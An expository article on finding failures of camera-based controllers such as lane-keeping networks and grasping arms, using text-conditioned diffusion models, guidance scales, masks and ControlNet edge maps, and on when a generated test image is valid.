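# Text-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Finding Failures of Camera-Based Controllers

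## Camera-based controllers and the search for their failures

A camera-based controller converts camera images into control commands, such as a steering angle, a braking force or the motion of a robot arm. It usually contains a neural network trained on recorded examples. A network that works well on images similar to those examples can fail when the scene looks different, such as at night, in fog or beside unfamiliar buildings. Since about 2023, researchers have searched for such failures with text-conditioned diffusion models, which generate an image from a written description or edit an existing image to match one. For example, a tester can enter "dust storm", have the model edit a road scene to match, and check how the controller responds. A failure on the edited image doesn't prove that the controller would fail in a real dust storm, because the image is only the model's rendering of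 one.

### Three controllers

Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, described DAVE-2, a lane-keeping network from NVIDIA. It takes an image from a single forward-facing camera and outputs 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres (r is infinite on a straight road). The training data came from about 72 hours of human driving, by day and by night, in weather that included fog, snow and rain. The data had no labels for lane markings, and training adjusted the network's roughly 250,000 parameters until its steering command came close to the human driver's. A network trained only on good driving doesn't learn to correct its mistakes and slowly drifts off the road, so the team added shifted and rotated views, each with a steering command that would bring the car back into position within two seconds. DAVE-2 is tiny by present standards, but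 testers still use it. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) included it among the four lane-keeping systems in their experiments for *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*.

A robot arm that picks objects out of a bin has the same basic structure. The network in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016) takes the current camera image, an earlier image of the bin without the gripper in view, and a candidate motion of the gripper, and estimates the probability that the motion will end in a successful grasp. A search procedure scores 64 candidate motions with the network, keeps the best six, samples 64 more around them, and after three such rounds sends the best motion to the arm. It repeats this search two to five times a second. The gripper closes when the estimated probability of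 success without moving is at least 90% of that for the best motion. Training used more than 800,000 grasp attempts, made by 6 to 14 robots over two months.

Some controllers use a neural network only for perception and compute the control command separately. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) studies an aircraft-taxiing system in which a network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a one-line formula converts the two estimates into a steering command. The "system under test", meaning the system whose failures a tester is looking for, can be the whole controller or only the perception network.

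### The closed loop, and what counts as a failure

All three controllers work in a closed loop: each command moves the machine, and the move changes the next image. In discrete steps k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the loop reads

I_k = C(s_k, E)

u_k = π(I_k)

s_{k+1} = F(s_k, u_k)

where s_k is the state of the machine (for a car, roughly its position, heading and speed), C is the camera, I_k the image, π the controller, u_k the command and F the physics that carries the machine to its next state. E is the environment. Chakraborty and Bansal count buildings and obstacles as part of E, along with weather, time of day and the parameters of the camera. A text prompt changes E as it appears in the image. Real snow would change F as well, because tyres lose grip, and an image edit leaves that out.

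A failure is a trajectory s_0, s_1, s_2, ... that violates a stated requirement. The taxiing aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centreline, a car must stay in its lane and hit nothing, and a grasping arm must be holding an object at the end of its attempt. The requirement has to be stated before the test, because otherwise any odd-looking command could count as a failure.

Testers check controllers in two ways. A single-image test compares the system's output on one image with the correct output, and the output has no effect on later images. A closed-loop test lets each command change what the camera records next. Bojarski and colleagues ran a closed-loop test before they took DAVE-2 onto the road. Their simulator played back recorded video but shifted each frame to show the view from where the network's steering would have put the car. When the virtual car strayed more than one metre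 from the lane centre, the simulator counted an intervention and reset the car. The score deducted six seconds for each intervention, so ten interventions in 600 seconds gave an "autonomy" of 90%. The weather in the simulator was the weather on the day of the recording.

The two kinds of test can disagree in either direction. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and its network processes 30 frames a second. If the network gets one frame badly wrong, the car travels about 67 centimetres before the next frame arrives, and the next command may correct the error. If the network instead holds the car one degree off course, each output is only slightly wrong, but the car is a metre out of position in just under three seconds. The effect of an error also depends on where it happens. Chakraborty and Bansal give the example of a drone, for which the same vision error is more dangerous near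 a wall than in an empty hallway. In their taxiing study, they compared the real network with a hypothetical one that estimates position perfectly, which let them attribute the additional failures to vision. These failures clustered near the edges of the runway. An aircraft there that points away from the centreline has little runway in view, so the network estimates its position poorly where the aircraft has the least room for error.

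### Why nobody can list the images

For ordinary software, a tester can often write down the set of allowed inputs, but this is hard to do for camera images. A small colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible arrays has more than 470,000 digits. Almost all of these arrays look like random noise. As Chakraborty and Bansal point out, not every array is a valid picture of the real world, and no formula separates the valid ones from the rest. There is also no formula for C, the map from the machine's state to the image. Some researchers have replaced C with a simpler learned model, but the failures they find are then only as accurate as that model.

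The remaining option is to sample, which means putting the machine in some state, obtaining an image, and observing what the controller does. Chakraborty and Bansal did this with a flight simulator on a grid of 101 × 101 × 101 states, a little over a million, and computed from which of them the aircraft would eventually leave the runway. This is about as thorough as sampling gets, but each such computation covers only one runway at one time of day, because the search varies the state s and holds the environment E fixed. Another time of day, or a wet runway, would require another million images and a simulator that can render them.

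Driving simulators can render relatively few driving conditions. Most run on game engines such as Unity or Unreal, where someone has to model every building, cloud and puddle. Udacity's simulator, which researchers use widely, offers different times of day, rain, snow and fog. Baresi and colleagues observe that adding a condition takes development effort and knowledge of the engine, and that even when a simulator offers many conditions, its images still differ from those of a real camera.

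### The operational design domain

A test ought to reach the range of conditions in which a vehicle is designed to drive itself, including types of road, regions, speeds, weather and light. The car industry calls this range the operational design domain (ODD), and ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023) provides a hierarchy of terms for specifying it. A manufacturer may define the ODD narrowly. The original text of UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), the international approval rule for automated lane-keeping systems, applied only on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between the directions of traffic, and at up to 60 km/h. An amendment on GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) page raised the speed limit to 130 km/h. However, a regulatory text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, describes automated driving systems as capable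 of managing "all driving situations reasonably expected" within the ODD without further input from the driver.

Baresi and colleagues write that Regulation 157 and the standard ISO 21448 demand extensive coverage of the ODD, though the documents' own wording is a little softer. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), gives guidance on avoiding unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", where a system works as built but was not specified or did not perform well enough, such as a network that loses the lane at dusk. The regulation's annex on safety assessment requires the manufacturer to show that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk within the declared ODD. The approval authority checks whether the validation plans are robust enough, for instance whether they give "reasonable coverage of chosen scenarios". The safety claim therefore covers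 the whole ODD, while the tests behind it cover chosen scenarios and can miss conditions that nobody thought of or that no simulator could render.

Pressure to close that gap is growing. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, which include a shared validation method, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the approach as a safety case, a structured argument in which the manufacturer must demonstrate the absence of unreasonable risk. The law firm Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) noted that the draft emphasized defining the operational design domain (ODD).

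### What a diffusion model does

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise step by step. Its training begins with the reverse process, the ruin of a good image. Let x_0 be a training photograph, scaled so that its pixel values centre on zero, and let e be an array of the same size full of random numbers from a normal distribution. The noised image at level t is

x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · e

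The designer fixes the numbers a_t in advance, and they fall from almost 1 at the first level to almost 0 at the last. At a_t = 0.81, the mixture is 0.9 times the photograph plus about 0.44 times the noise, and the scene is still easy to recognise. At a_t = 0.01, it is 0.1 times the photograph plus about 0.995 times the noise, and none of the photograph is visible to the eye.

A neural network then receives x_t, the level t and the photograph's caption, and has to predict e. The training program added the noise itself and so knows the right answer; it adjusts the network to shrink the squared difference between the predicted and the actual noise. After many millions of such exercises the network can estimate, for any noisy array and any caption, which part of the array is noise. Call that estimate ê. Turning the formula around gives a guess at the clean image:

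guess at x_0 = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · ê) / √a_t

At high noise levels this guess is a blur, roughly an average over all the scenes that fit the caption, so the generator takes only a small step towards it. It starts from pure noise, computes the guess, mixes the guess with noise at the next lower level, and repeats, often for a few dozen rounds. Coarse layout settles in the early rounds and texture in the late ones. The caption affects every round, so "a country road at night" and "a country road at noon" produce different pictures from the same initial noise, and a different initial noise under the same caption gives a different road.

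Running a large network over every pixel dozens of times takes a lot of computation. Latent diffusion, the design behind the widely used generator Stable Diffusion, avoids much of this by working on a compressed version of the image. An encoder network first turns the photograph into a much smaller array, the latent. Noising and denoising happen there, and a decoder network then turns the finished latent back into pixels. In the first versions of Stable Diffusion, an image of 512 × 512 pixels in three colours became a latent of 64 × 64 × 4 numbers, 48 times fewer. This compression is possible because most of the numbers in a photograph describe fine texture that a decoder can fill in plausibly. The drawback for testing is that a distant lane marking is also fine detail, and the decoder can alter it slightly.

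### From a training set for each weather to a sentence

Testers were changing the weather in driving images well before text-conditioned diffusion models existed. *DeepTest* (2017), by Tian, Pei and colleagues, used simple image operations to blur and geometrically distort road photographs, add a fog effect, and draw lines across them for rain. It identified errors using metamorphic testing, a software engineering method for cases where the correct output is unknown. For example, sin(−1.3) must be the negative of sin(1.3), so a program that breaks this rule has a bug even if nobody knows either value. The corresponding rule for driving is that, since rain doesn't move the road, adding it to an image should leave the steering angle roughly the same.

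Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, kept the rule but replaced the filters. They objected that a dimmed picture with smoke mixed in is not fog, and that when a controller fails on it, one cannot tell whether the controller or the test is at fault. Their tool used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks are trained against each other, a generator to produce images and a discriminator to tell them from real ones. The design, called UNIT, maps fair-weather and bad-weather images into a common internal code, so it can encode a sunny frame and decode it as a snowy one. It needs example images of each weather, but they don't have to be matched pairs of the same road. The team took 1,000 frames from a YouTube video of driving in heavy snow and 1,000 from a video of hard rain, removing by hand the frames that showed windscreen wipers.

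They then ran three steering models from a Udacity competition on the original and translated frames and counted how often a model's steering angles for the two versions of a frame differed by more than a set bound.

| Steering model | Snow, over 10° | Snow, over 40° | Rain, over 10° | Rain, over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
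| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the tool finds thousands of inconsistencies and can rank models by robustness, and the differences between models are large. Autumn's results are odd, though, because in rain every frame that was off by at least 10 degrees was also off by at least 40. The team suspects that Autumn suffers because it has no memory of earlier frames. But Autumn also computes optical flow, the apparent motion between frames, before it steers, and the GAN translated each frame separately. Small inconsistencies between neighbouring frames could register as violent motion, in which case the GAN caused some of the 5,279 failures. The counts are not enough to tell whether this happened. The team judged the realism of the images by eye and compared steering on recorded frames, without driving a simulated car.

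The larger obstacle was that testers had to find footage, clean it and train again for every new condition, and there may be little footage of a dust storm or a burning verge. Baresi and colleagues criticise DeepRoad and a similar tool, TACTICS, for this. A pretrained text-to-image model has already learned from a very large number of captioned pictures, so the tester supplies only an image and a sentence. Baresi and colleagues could therefore list 52 conditions, including "dust storm", "seaside" and "Cairo", without collecting a photograph of any of them. But the tester gives up control over the examples. DeepRoad's developers knew which thousand frames represented heavy snow, whereas a pretrained model learned what "heavy snow" means from pictures the tester didn't choose, probably few of them taken by a camera behind a windscreen.

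The approach has spread quickly. Song, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, found 91 studies that use generative models of various kinds, diffusion models among them, to test driving systems. Those that edit or generate camera images differ a good deal in their machinery, but most of them go through some version of the same procedure:

1. Choose a condition, a describable change to the scene such as night, fog or a trash can on the table. It may come from a standard's list of ODD conditions, from an engineer's hunch or from a language model.
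2. Generate the image, usually starting from a recorded or simulated frame. Text alone may move the road, so many methods add a mask or an edge map (the latter often through an add-on network called ControlNet) to hold the layout in place.
3. Check the result. If the generator has widened the road or invented a junction, the old steering angle is no longer the right answer, and the image has to go.
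4. Run the system under test, on single images or in a closed loop, and compare what it does with the stated requirement.
5. Interpret the failures: work out whether the controller, the picture or the assumed correct answer was wrong, and whether the failures have a condition in common that an engineer could reproduce in front of a real camera.

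## How text, masks and edge maps steer a generated scene

A tester who edits a road scene wants to change some parts and keep the rest, and methods of steering a generator differ in which parts they change. This section compares them using an invented frame from a forward-facing camera, 512 by 512 pixels, taken on a dry afternoon. A two-lane road bends gently to the left, three cars are parked along the right-hand kerb, a pedestrian waits at a crossing, and a traffic light further on is red. The controller should follow the bend and brake for the light. The tester wants the same street under the prompt "night, heavy rain". Because the frame is invented, the effects of each method on it are inferred from how the method works.

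### Text and the guidance scale

The caption's effect on the image is often too weak. Most generators strengthen it with classifier-free guidance, the method that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training, the program sometimes replaces the caption with an empty one, so a single network learns to estimate the noise both with and without a prompt. During generation it makes both estimates in each round and combines them:

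e = e(no prompt) + s · [e(prompt) − e(no prompt)]

Here s is the guidance scale. At s = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at s = 1 the formula returns the ordinary estimate with the prompt. When s is above 1, the formula shifts the estimate further in the same direction as the prompt did.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. Write p(x) for the probability of a noisy image x and p(x | prompt) for its probability given the prompt. A well-trained network's noise estimate is approximately −σ times the gradient of the log-probability, where σ = √(1 − a_t) is the share of noise in the mixture. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the prompt fits a given image, p(prompt | x), is proportional to p(x | prompt) / p(x). Suppose we want to favour images that fit the prompt well. We can sample from a distribution proportional to p(x) · p(prompt | x)^s, and the gradient of its logarithm is

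∇log p(x) + s · [∇log p(x | prompt) − ∇log p(x)]

Multiplying by −σ gives the guidance formula, which Ho and Salimans write with a weight w, where s = 1 + w. They point out that the argument holds only for exact gradients. A real network's estimates may not be the gradient of any function, so the evidence for the method is empirical.

For example, at a noise level where a_t = 0.36, the noisy image is 0.6 times the clean image plus 0.8 times the noise. One pixel of the afternoon sky has a noisy value of 0.50, and the network estimates its noise as 0.40 without the prompt and 0.45 with it.

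| | Combined noise estimate | Guess at the clean pixel |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 0.40 | (0.50 − 0.32) / 0.6 = 0.30 |
| s = 1 | 0.45 | (0.50 − 0.36) / 0.6 = 0.23 |
| s = 10 | 0.90 | (0.50 − 0.72) / 0.6 = −0.37 |

With zero as mid-grey, the prompt alone makes the sky slightly darker, and a scale of 10 makes it dark. The formula reaches −0.37 by extrapolating below the values implied by either of the network's estimates, which is why high scales can produce harsh, over-contrasted pictures.

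High scales also reduce variety. If a black street in a downpour fits "night, heavy rain" with probability 0.9 and a drizzly dusk fits it with probability 0.6, a scale of 1 favours the downpour by a factor of 1.5, and a scale of 10 favours it by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. *Generative Models* (2026) describes the same trade-off between diversity and agreement with the prompt. A hundred images generated at a high scale may therefore all show the most typical rainy night, with hardly any of the borderline cases where a controller might also fail.

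At any scale, the text does not fix the layout. *InstructPix2Pix* (Brooks, Holynski and Efros, 2022) notes that the prompts "a picture of a cat" and "a picture of a black cat" can produce completely different cats. From text alone, our tester would get some street on a rainy night, perhaps one that bends to the right and has no crossing. The original steering angle would not apply to that street, so someone would have to label the new image from scratch.

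### Starting from a partly noised photograph

The simplest way to keep the layout is to start from the original frame. In *SDEdit*, Meng, He and colleagues (2021) add noise to an input image up to an intermediate level t₀ and then denoise it as usual. At t₀ = 0 the output is the input, and at t₀ = 1 the generator starts from pure noise, so the input has no influence. Their model took no text. They used it to turn coarse coloured strokes into photographs and found that t₀ values between 0.3 and 0.6 worked well for reasonable inputs. If Stable Diffusion replaces their model, a new prompt can guide the denoising.

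More noise makes the result more realistic but less faithful to the input. Meng and colleagues suggest finding t₀ by trial on one image and using it for the whole set. They also prove an upper limit on the squared difference between input and output. This limit rises with the noise level and applies to the sum over the whole image, so it does little to ensure that a red lamp covering a handful of pixels is preserved.

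A change from day to night is hard for this method because noise destroys small details first and overall brightness last. Suppose the sky covers 2,000 of the numbers the model works on, each with a value of 0.8. At a_t = 0.01, where a person sees only static, the sky still adds 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 to the average of those numbers. The noise in that average is only about 0.02, so a network can still detect that the sky was bright. For a distant lane marking that covers a dozen numbers, the noise in the average is about 0.29, which is enough to hide a similar signal. A low t₀ would therefore keep the markings on our street but produce a gloomy afternoon instead of night. A t₀ high enough for night would probably lose the markings, the pedestrian and the traffic light.

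Brooks and colleagues saw something similar when they compared SDEdit with their own editor. SDEdit did reasonably well when the content stayed roughly constant and the style changed, but it had trouble preserving the identity of objects when they asked for larger changes.

### Instruction editing and its two scales

InstructPix2Pix, by Brooks and colleagues, edits an image according to a command such as "make it night with heavy rain". Nobody had a large collection of photographs from before and after such edits, so the team generated one. They wrote 700 examples of a caption, an instruction and the edited caption, then fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on them to generate about 454,000 more. They used Stable Diffusion to generate an image for each caption, and kept the two images in each example alike with Prompt-to-Prompt, which reuses part of the first image's internal computation for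 the second. They generated 100 candidate pairs per example, with varying degrees of sharing, and filtered them with CLIP, a model that measures how well images and texts match.

The editing network estimates noise from the noisy image, the input image I and the instruction T. In training, the program blanked I alone in 5% of examples, T alone in another 5%, and both in a further 5%. This allows guidance with two scales, where ∅ marks a blank:

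e = e(∅, ∅) + s_I · [e(I, ∅) − e(∅, ∅)] + s_T · [e(I, T) − e(I, ∅)]

The first bracket is the shift in the estimate due to the input image, and the second is the further shift due to the instruction. With both scales at 1, the other terms cancel and leave e(I, T), the plain estimate. Raising s_I keeps the output closer to the input, and raising s_T makes the edit stronger.

Either scale can be too high. Baresi and colleagues show that an excessive text scale damages the road, while an excessive image scale leaves the edit incomplete. On our street, too high a text scale could bend the road another way or scatter lights across it, and too high an image scale could leave wet tarmac under an afternoon sky. Brooks and colleagues usually got the best results with a text scale s_T between 5 and 10 and an image scale s_I between 1 and 1.5, and adjusted both for each image. For driving, Baresi and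 colleagues fixed them at 10 and 2. Their image scale is above the usual range, which keeps the output closer to the input image. Fixed scales are practical for thousands of frames, but some frames will be edited too much and others too little.

This training doesn't single out the parts of a scene that matter to a driver. Brooks and colleagues report excessive changes, failures to isolate the object named in the instruction, and difficulty with counting and spatial relations. Edits can also have sensible side effects. When they added boats to a lake, ripples appeared around the boats, and a new skyline came with its reflection. In our frame, "heavy rain" could add streaks of reflected light to the road, as real rain does. A streak that looked like a lane line would be a fair test of the controller. If the edit moved an actual lane line, the old steering angle would be wrong, but the formula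 would treat that change as a consequence of the instruction too.

### A mask over the road

Inpainting protects part of the image outright. The tester supplies a mask m, equal to 1 where the image must stay and 0 elsewhere. One simple way to apply it is to overwrite the protected part after every denoising round:

x_t ← m · (original image, noised to level t) + (1 − m) · (current x_t)

At every denoising step, the network therefore receives the true road at the right noise level and can generate surroundings that match it. Other inpainting models take the mask and the protected pixels as additional inputs. In latent diffusion, each cell of the 64 × 64 latent covers 8 × 8 pixels of a 512 × 512 image, so a mask applied there has coarse edges. Pasting the original pixels back at the end restores the protected part exactly.

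Baresi and colleagues protect every pixel of the class "road". The mask comes from their simulator, so it has no segmentation errors, unlike one that a network estimates from a recorded photograph. The road therefore keeps its shape, markings and position, which preserves most of what determines the correct steering for a lane-keeping controller.

The disadvantage is that the road's appearance stays the same too. Our street would have a black sky, rain and lit windows around a strip of dry, sunlit tarmac. The road would have no puddles, glare or headlight beams, and those may be what makes a rainy night hard. Inpainting is therefore safer partly because it makes a smaller change, and Baresi and colleagues' measurements support this. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, on the controllers' training data and used its reconstruction error to measure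 how unfamiliar the edited images were. From the most familiar group of conditions to the least, the average error rose from 0.074 to 0.218 for instruction editing, but only from 0.067 to 0.078 for inpainting.

The mask also has to fit the task. A controller that brakes also needs to see pedestrians and traffic lights, but both lie outside the road mask, so the generator can paint over them. This applies even to a pedestrian in the middle of the road, because the person's pixels don't belong to the class "road".

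### ControlNet

To make a road look wet without changing its shape, a tester needs to hold the geometry constant while varying the appearance. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) introduces ControlNet, which does this by adding a trainable branch to an already trained text-to-image model. The branch takes a control image, such as an edge map, as input and adjusts the generator's internal features at each denoising step.

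A diffusion network consists of blocks. A block with parameters Θ turns a feature map x, a grid with a list of numbers at every position, into another feature map y:

y = F(x; Θ)

ControlNet freezes Θ and makes a copy of the block with its own parameters Θ_c, which training can change. Two extra layers, Z₁ and Z₂, connect the copy to the original. Each is a 1 × 1 convolution, which multiplies the list of numbers at every position by the same matrix and adds a constant. With c as the encoded control image, the new output is

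y_c = F(x; Θ) + Z₂( F( x + Z₁(c); Θ_c ) )

All the weights and constants in Z₁ and Z₂ start at zero, so before the first training step the second term is zero whatever the control image contains, and y_c = y. Training therefore starts with the original generator's picture quality intact. Since Z₁(c) is also zero, the copy initially receives the same input as the original block and can reuse what that block learned from billions of images.

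A branch can still learn when its output is initially multiplied by zero. Consider a single connection in Z₂, with output z = w · f + b, where f is a number from the copy and w and b start at zero. The gradient of the training error with respect to w is f times its gradient with respect to z. This product is generally not zero, so the first update changes w. The gradient with respect to f is w times the gradient with respect to z, which is zero, so the first update doesn't change the copy. From the second update on, w is no longer zero and the error signal reaches the copy too.

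Zhang and colleagues tested whether the zeros matter by giving the connecting layers ordinary random starting values. Performance fell to about the level of a much smaller branch without the copied blocks. They think the random values destroyed the knowledge in the copied blocks. With the zeros, the pictures looked good throughout training but at first didn't match the control image. The model then began to follow it quite suddenly, usually within 10,000 steps.

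In Stable Diffusion, the branch copies the 12 encoder blocks and the middle block, and adds its outputs to the connections that lead into the decoder. Training with the branch takes about 23% more memory and 34% more time per step than training without it. The team also blanked half of the captions during training so that the branch would learn to recognise, for example, a house from its outline alone. The original design needs a separately trained branch for every kind of control image, though a user can combine several branches by adding their outputs. *OmniControlNet* (2024) set out to remove the need for separate branches.

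For our street, the tester would extract the edges of the afternoon frame and generate a new image from them with the prompt "night, heavy rain". The kerbs, lane markings and parked cars should keep their outlines while the road turns dark and wet. Some unwanted outlines would stay too. If a tree cast a sharp shadow across the road in the afternoon, the edge map would include the shadow's outline, and the generator might turn it into a crack or a painted line in the night scene.

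Baresi and colleagues combine ControlNet with the two earlier methods and call the result inpainting with refinement. They first repaint everything except the road, then add 50% noise to the whole picture and denoise it using the prompt and the edge map of the original frame. This second step lets the light and colour of the road adapt to its new surroundings. They found that adding more than 50% noise risked changing the road too much.

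### What each layout fixes

An edge map is only one kind of control image. Each kind records some properties of the scene, and the generator fills in the rest from the prompt and what it learned in training. Which properties the control image records matters for the traffic light in our frame.

| Layout | What it fixes | What it leaves free | The red traffic light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge map | Outlines, including painted lane markings | Colour, material, light | Outline of the housing, any colour |
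| Depth map | Distance of every surface | Everything flat, such as lane markings and the faces of signs | Pole and housing, any colour |
| Segmentation map | The class of every pixel | Colour, texture, the way a car faces, the border between touching cars | Labelled "traffic light", any colour |
| 2D boxes | Class, position and size in the image | Outline, heading, distance | A labelled rectangle, any colour |
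| 3D boxes and a road map | Position, size and heading of listed objects, layout of the road | Exact shape, background, anything not listed | Present only if the list includes traffic lights |

None of these layouts fixes the colour of a traffic light. A generated street could follow its segmentation map perfectly and still show a green light where the test needs a red one, so the controller should drive on instead of braking. Adding "red traffic light" to the prompt helps, but ordinary text isn't tied to a place in the image, so the red may end up on a car. *Layout-to-Image Generation with Localized Descriptions using ControlNet with Cross-Attention Control* (2024) addresses this by attaching descriptions to regions of the layout.

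Paint on a road has almost no thickness, so a depth map of our street contains no lane markings, and the generator may draw them anywhere or leave them out. Edge maps are therefore the better choice for lane-keeping. Depth may well be better for an arm that must not hit the rim of a bin, because a depth map records the rim's position in space and ignores the pattern on the bin's side.

The generator doesn't always follow the layout closely, either. Zhang and colleagues generated images from the segmentation maps of ADE20K, a collection of labelled everyday scenes, then segmented the results with a separate network. They measured intersection over union (IoU), the area where two regions overlap divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match. The segmentation network scored 0.58 on the real photographs and 0.35 on ControlNet's images. The other methods they compared scored between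 0.21 and 0.32. Some of the gap may come from the segmentation network being less accurate on generated pictures, but a tester still can't assume that a region labelled "pedestrian" will contain a recognisable one, which is why later steps check the output.

### Layouts for several cameras

Many driving systems use cameras on all sides of the car. If a generator edits each view separately, a van that spans two of them can be white in one and blue in the other. *MagicDrive* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) generates views for six cameras at once. It is based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and was trained on 700 recorded scenes from the nuScenes driving dataset.

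The tester describes the scene with a text, a road map seen from above, and a 3D box around each object, defined by its eight corners. The generator also receives the position, direction and optics of each camera. The road map is a grid, so it enters through a branch like ControlNet's. The text, boxes and camera data are lists of varying length and enter through cross-attention, in which each position in the image draws on the entries most relevant to it. Another attention layer lets each view draw on its left and right neighbours, which keeps a van that appears in two views the same colour in both.

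Gao and colleagues say they need true 3D boxes because a map from above, which the earlier system BEVGen used, has no heights, and boxes projected into the image, as in BEVControl, lose depth. Small objects also need to be encoded separately from the road map. When the team drew the objects into the map and dropped the box encoder, the IoU for vehicles in the generated images fell from 27.1 to 5.5 on a scale of 100.

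To measure how well the inputs controlled the images, they generated images from the annotations of the validation scenes and ran perception networks trained on real data. At a resolution of 224 × 400, a network that maps the surroundings scored 61.1 for road on the generated images and 72.2 on the real ones. A 3D object detector scored 12.3 in mean average precision (a summary of how many objects it finds and how many false alarms it raises), against 23.5 on real images. The detector's score fell by almost half even though the weather and time of day were the same. A tester who compares a generated rainy night with a real afternoon would wrongly attribute that loss to the rain, so it is fairer to compare the rainy night with an afternoon generated from the same layout.

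MagicDrive also shows that the controls interfere with one another. Guidance amplifies the difference between the conditional and unconditional estimates. If both receive the same road map, raising the guidance scale strengthens the other conditions but not the map. Gao and colleagues saw road accuracy fall steadily as they raised the scale from 1.5 to 4. When they blanked the map in the unconditional estimate, road accuracy rose markedly and vehicle accuracy fell slightly. Zhang and colleagues describe a related problem with ControlNet. When there is no prompt, adding the control image to both estimates removes the guidance, while adding it only to the conditional estimate makes the guidance too strong. A tester who raises the scale to get heavier rain may therefore get a less accurate road if the software gives both estimates the map, a setting few users check.

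Our prompt also runs into other limits of MagicDrive. Its nights are brighter than real ones, and Gao and colleagues suggest that diffusion models in general have difficulty with very dark images. The sky calculation above offers an explanation. A photograph's average brightness is still detectable even at the highest noise levels of training, so the network learns to rely on it. Generation starts from pure noise, whose average is close to mid-grey, and this pushes the network towards a mid-grey picture. A controller might cope with such a night and fail on a darker, real one. MagicDrive also failed to produce types of weather that were missing from nuScenes. Traffic lights aren't among its ten object classes, so the tester can't control whether the light that should stop our car appears.

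### Crowded scenes and newer generators

All the methods are weakest on small objects, and streets are full of them. If the traffic light in our frame measures 10 by 25 pixels, it covers about one latent cell by three, and the lit lamp covers only a fraction of one cell. *Active Learning Inspired ControlNet Guidance for Augmenting Semantic Segmentation Datasets* (Kniesel, Hermosilla and Ropinski, 2025) cites a finding by Kupyn and Rupprecht that ControlNet has trouble with complex scenes that contain many foreground and background objects. Kupyn and Rupprecht split the annotation into one mask per object, redraw each object separately with an inpainting ControlNet that follows its edges and estimated depth, and combine the results in order of depth. The generator can then work on a distant pedestrian separately from the rest of the scene. But redrawing objects separately can miss the light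 that passes between them, so on a wet night a car's headlights may not light the puddle beside it.

More generators have become available since these methods appeared. *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing* (2024), a survey, credits InstructPix2Pix as the first editor to follow written instructions and lists successors. One of them, FoI, applies each instruction only to the relevant region, which would help a tester add rain to the windscreen without changing the traffic light. *MagicDrive3D* (2024) generates multi-camera video and reconstructs a 3D street from it, a step towards video generators that can replace a whole simulator.

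*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent generators combine diffusion with transformers, the type of network behind large language models, but it describes ControlNet as widely adopted. The paper's testing method, HyNeA, adjusts a ControlNet-like branch for each test image. The paper mainly criticizes ControlNet for learning only from pairs of images and control signals, so the tests it can generate are limited by what those pairs cover.

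A trained ControlNet works with other versions of Stable Diffusion because they share the same arrangement of blocks. Zhang and colleagues showed this with models that hobbyists had fine-tuned. A transformer-based generator has a different arrangement, so it needs a new branch. The results for InstructPix2Pix, ControlNet and MagicDrive all come from the Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 families, which date from 2022. Newer models may well draw a better pedestrian, but the layout still doesn't contain the colour of the lamp, so even a more convincing image may show the wrong colour.

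## When a generated image is a valid test

An edited image is a valid test only if it shows the condition the tester asked for and the tester knows the correct output for it. If the prompt "night" produces a gloomy afternoon, a controller can pass without being tested on a night scene. If the edit bends the road the other way, the original steering angle is wrong, and a controller that follows the new bend will look faulty when compared against it.

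A night scene can be crude and cartoonish and still meet both requirements if every lane marking is in place. Photographic realism doesn't make up for an invented junction. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the set the system is meant to handle. They also separate validity from realism, using the example of a digitally altered dog that looks very unrealistic but is still recognisable as an animal. Ordinary software can often refuse bad input, as a square-root function does with a negative number, but a network that classifies animals will name an animal even when the picture shows a car.

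An image can be valid under this definition even if the edit changes its label, so Riccio and Tonella separately measured how often the label stayed the same. In one experiment, test generators altered images of the house number 5 until a classifier gave a different answer. Human assessors judged 90% of the images from Sinvad, a tool that perturbs the internal code of a generative network, to be valid house numbers, but only 9% of those valid images were still a 5. One image looked like a 1 to the assessors, so a classifier that answered "1" would have been right, but the test would have recorded an error.

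Diffusion models have the same problem. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, used Stable Diffusion to search for teddy bear images that a classifier got wrong. People judged 92 to 94% of these images valid, depending on the size of the search steps, but only 49 to 56% of the valid ones still showed a teddy bear. For pizza, 86 to 93% of the valid images still showed pizza. These percentages cover only images that the classifier apparently got wrong, and searching for such images favours ones that no longer show a bear. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DILLEMA*, report that more than 99.7% of their edited ImageNet pictures kept their labels. Their generator follows an edge map and doesn't search for wrong answers, which probably explains much of the difference.

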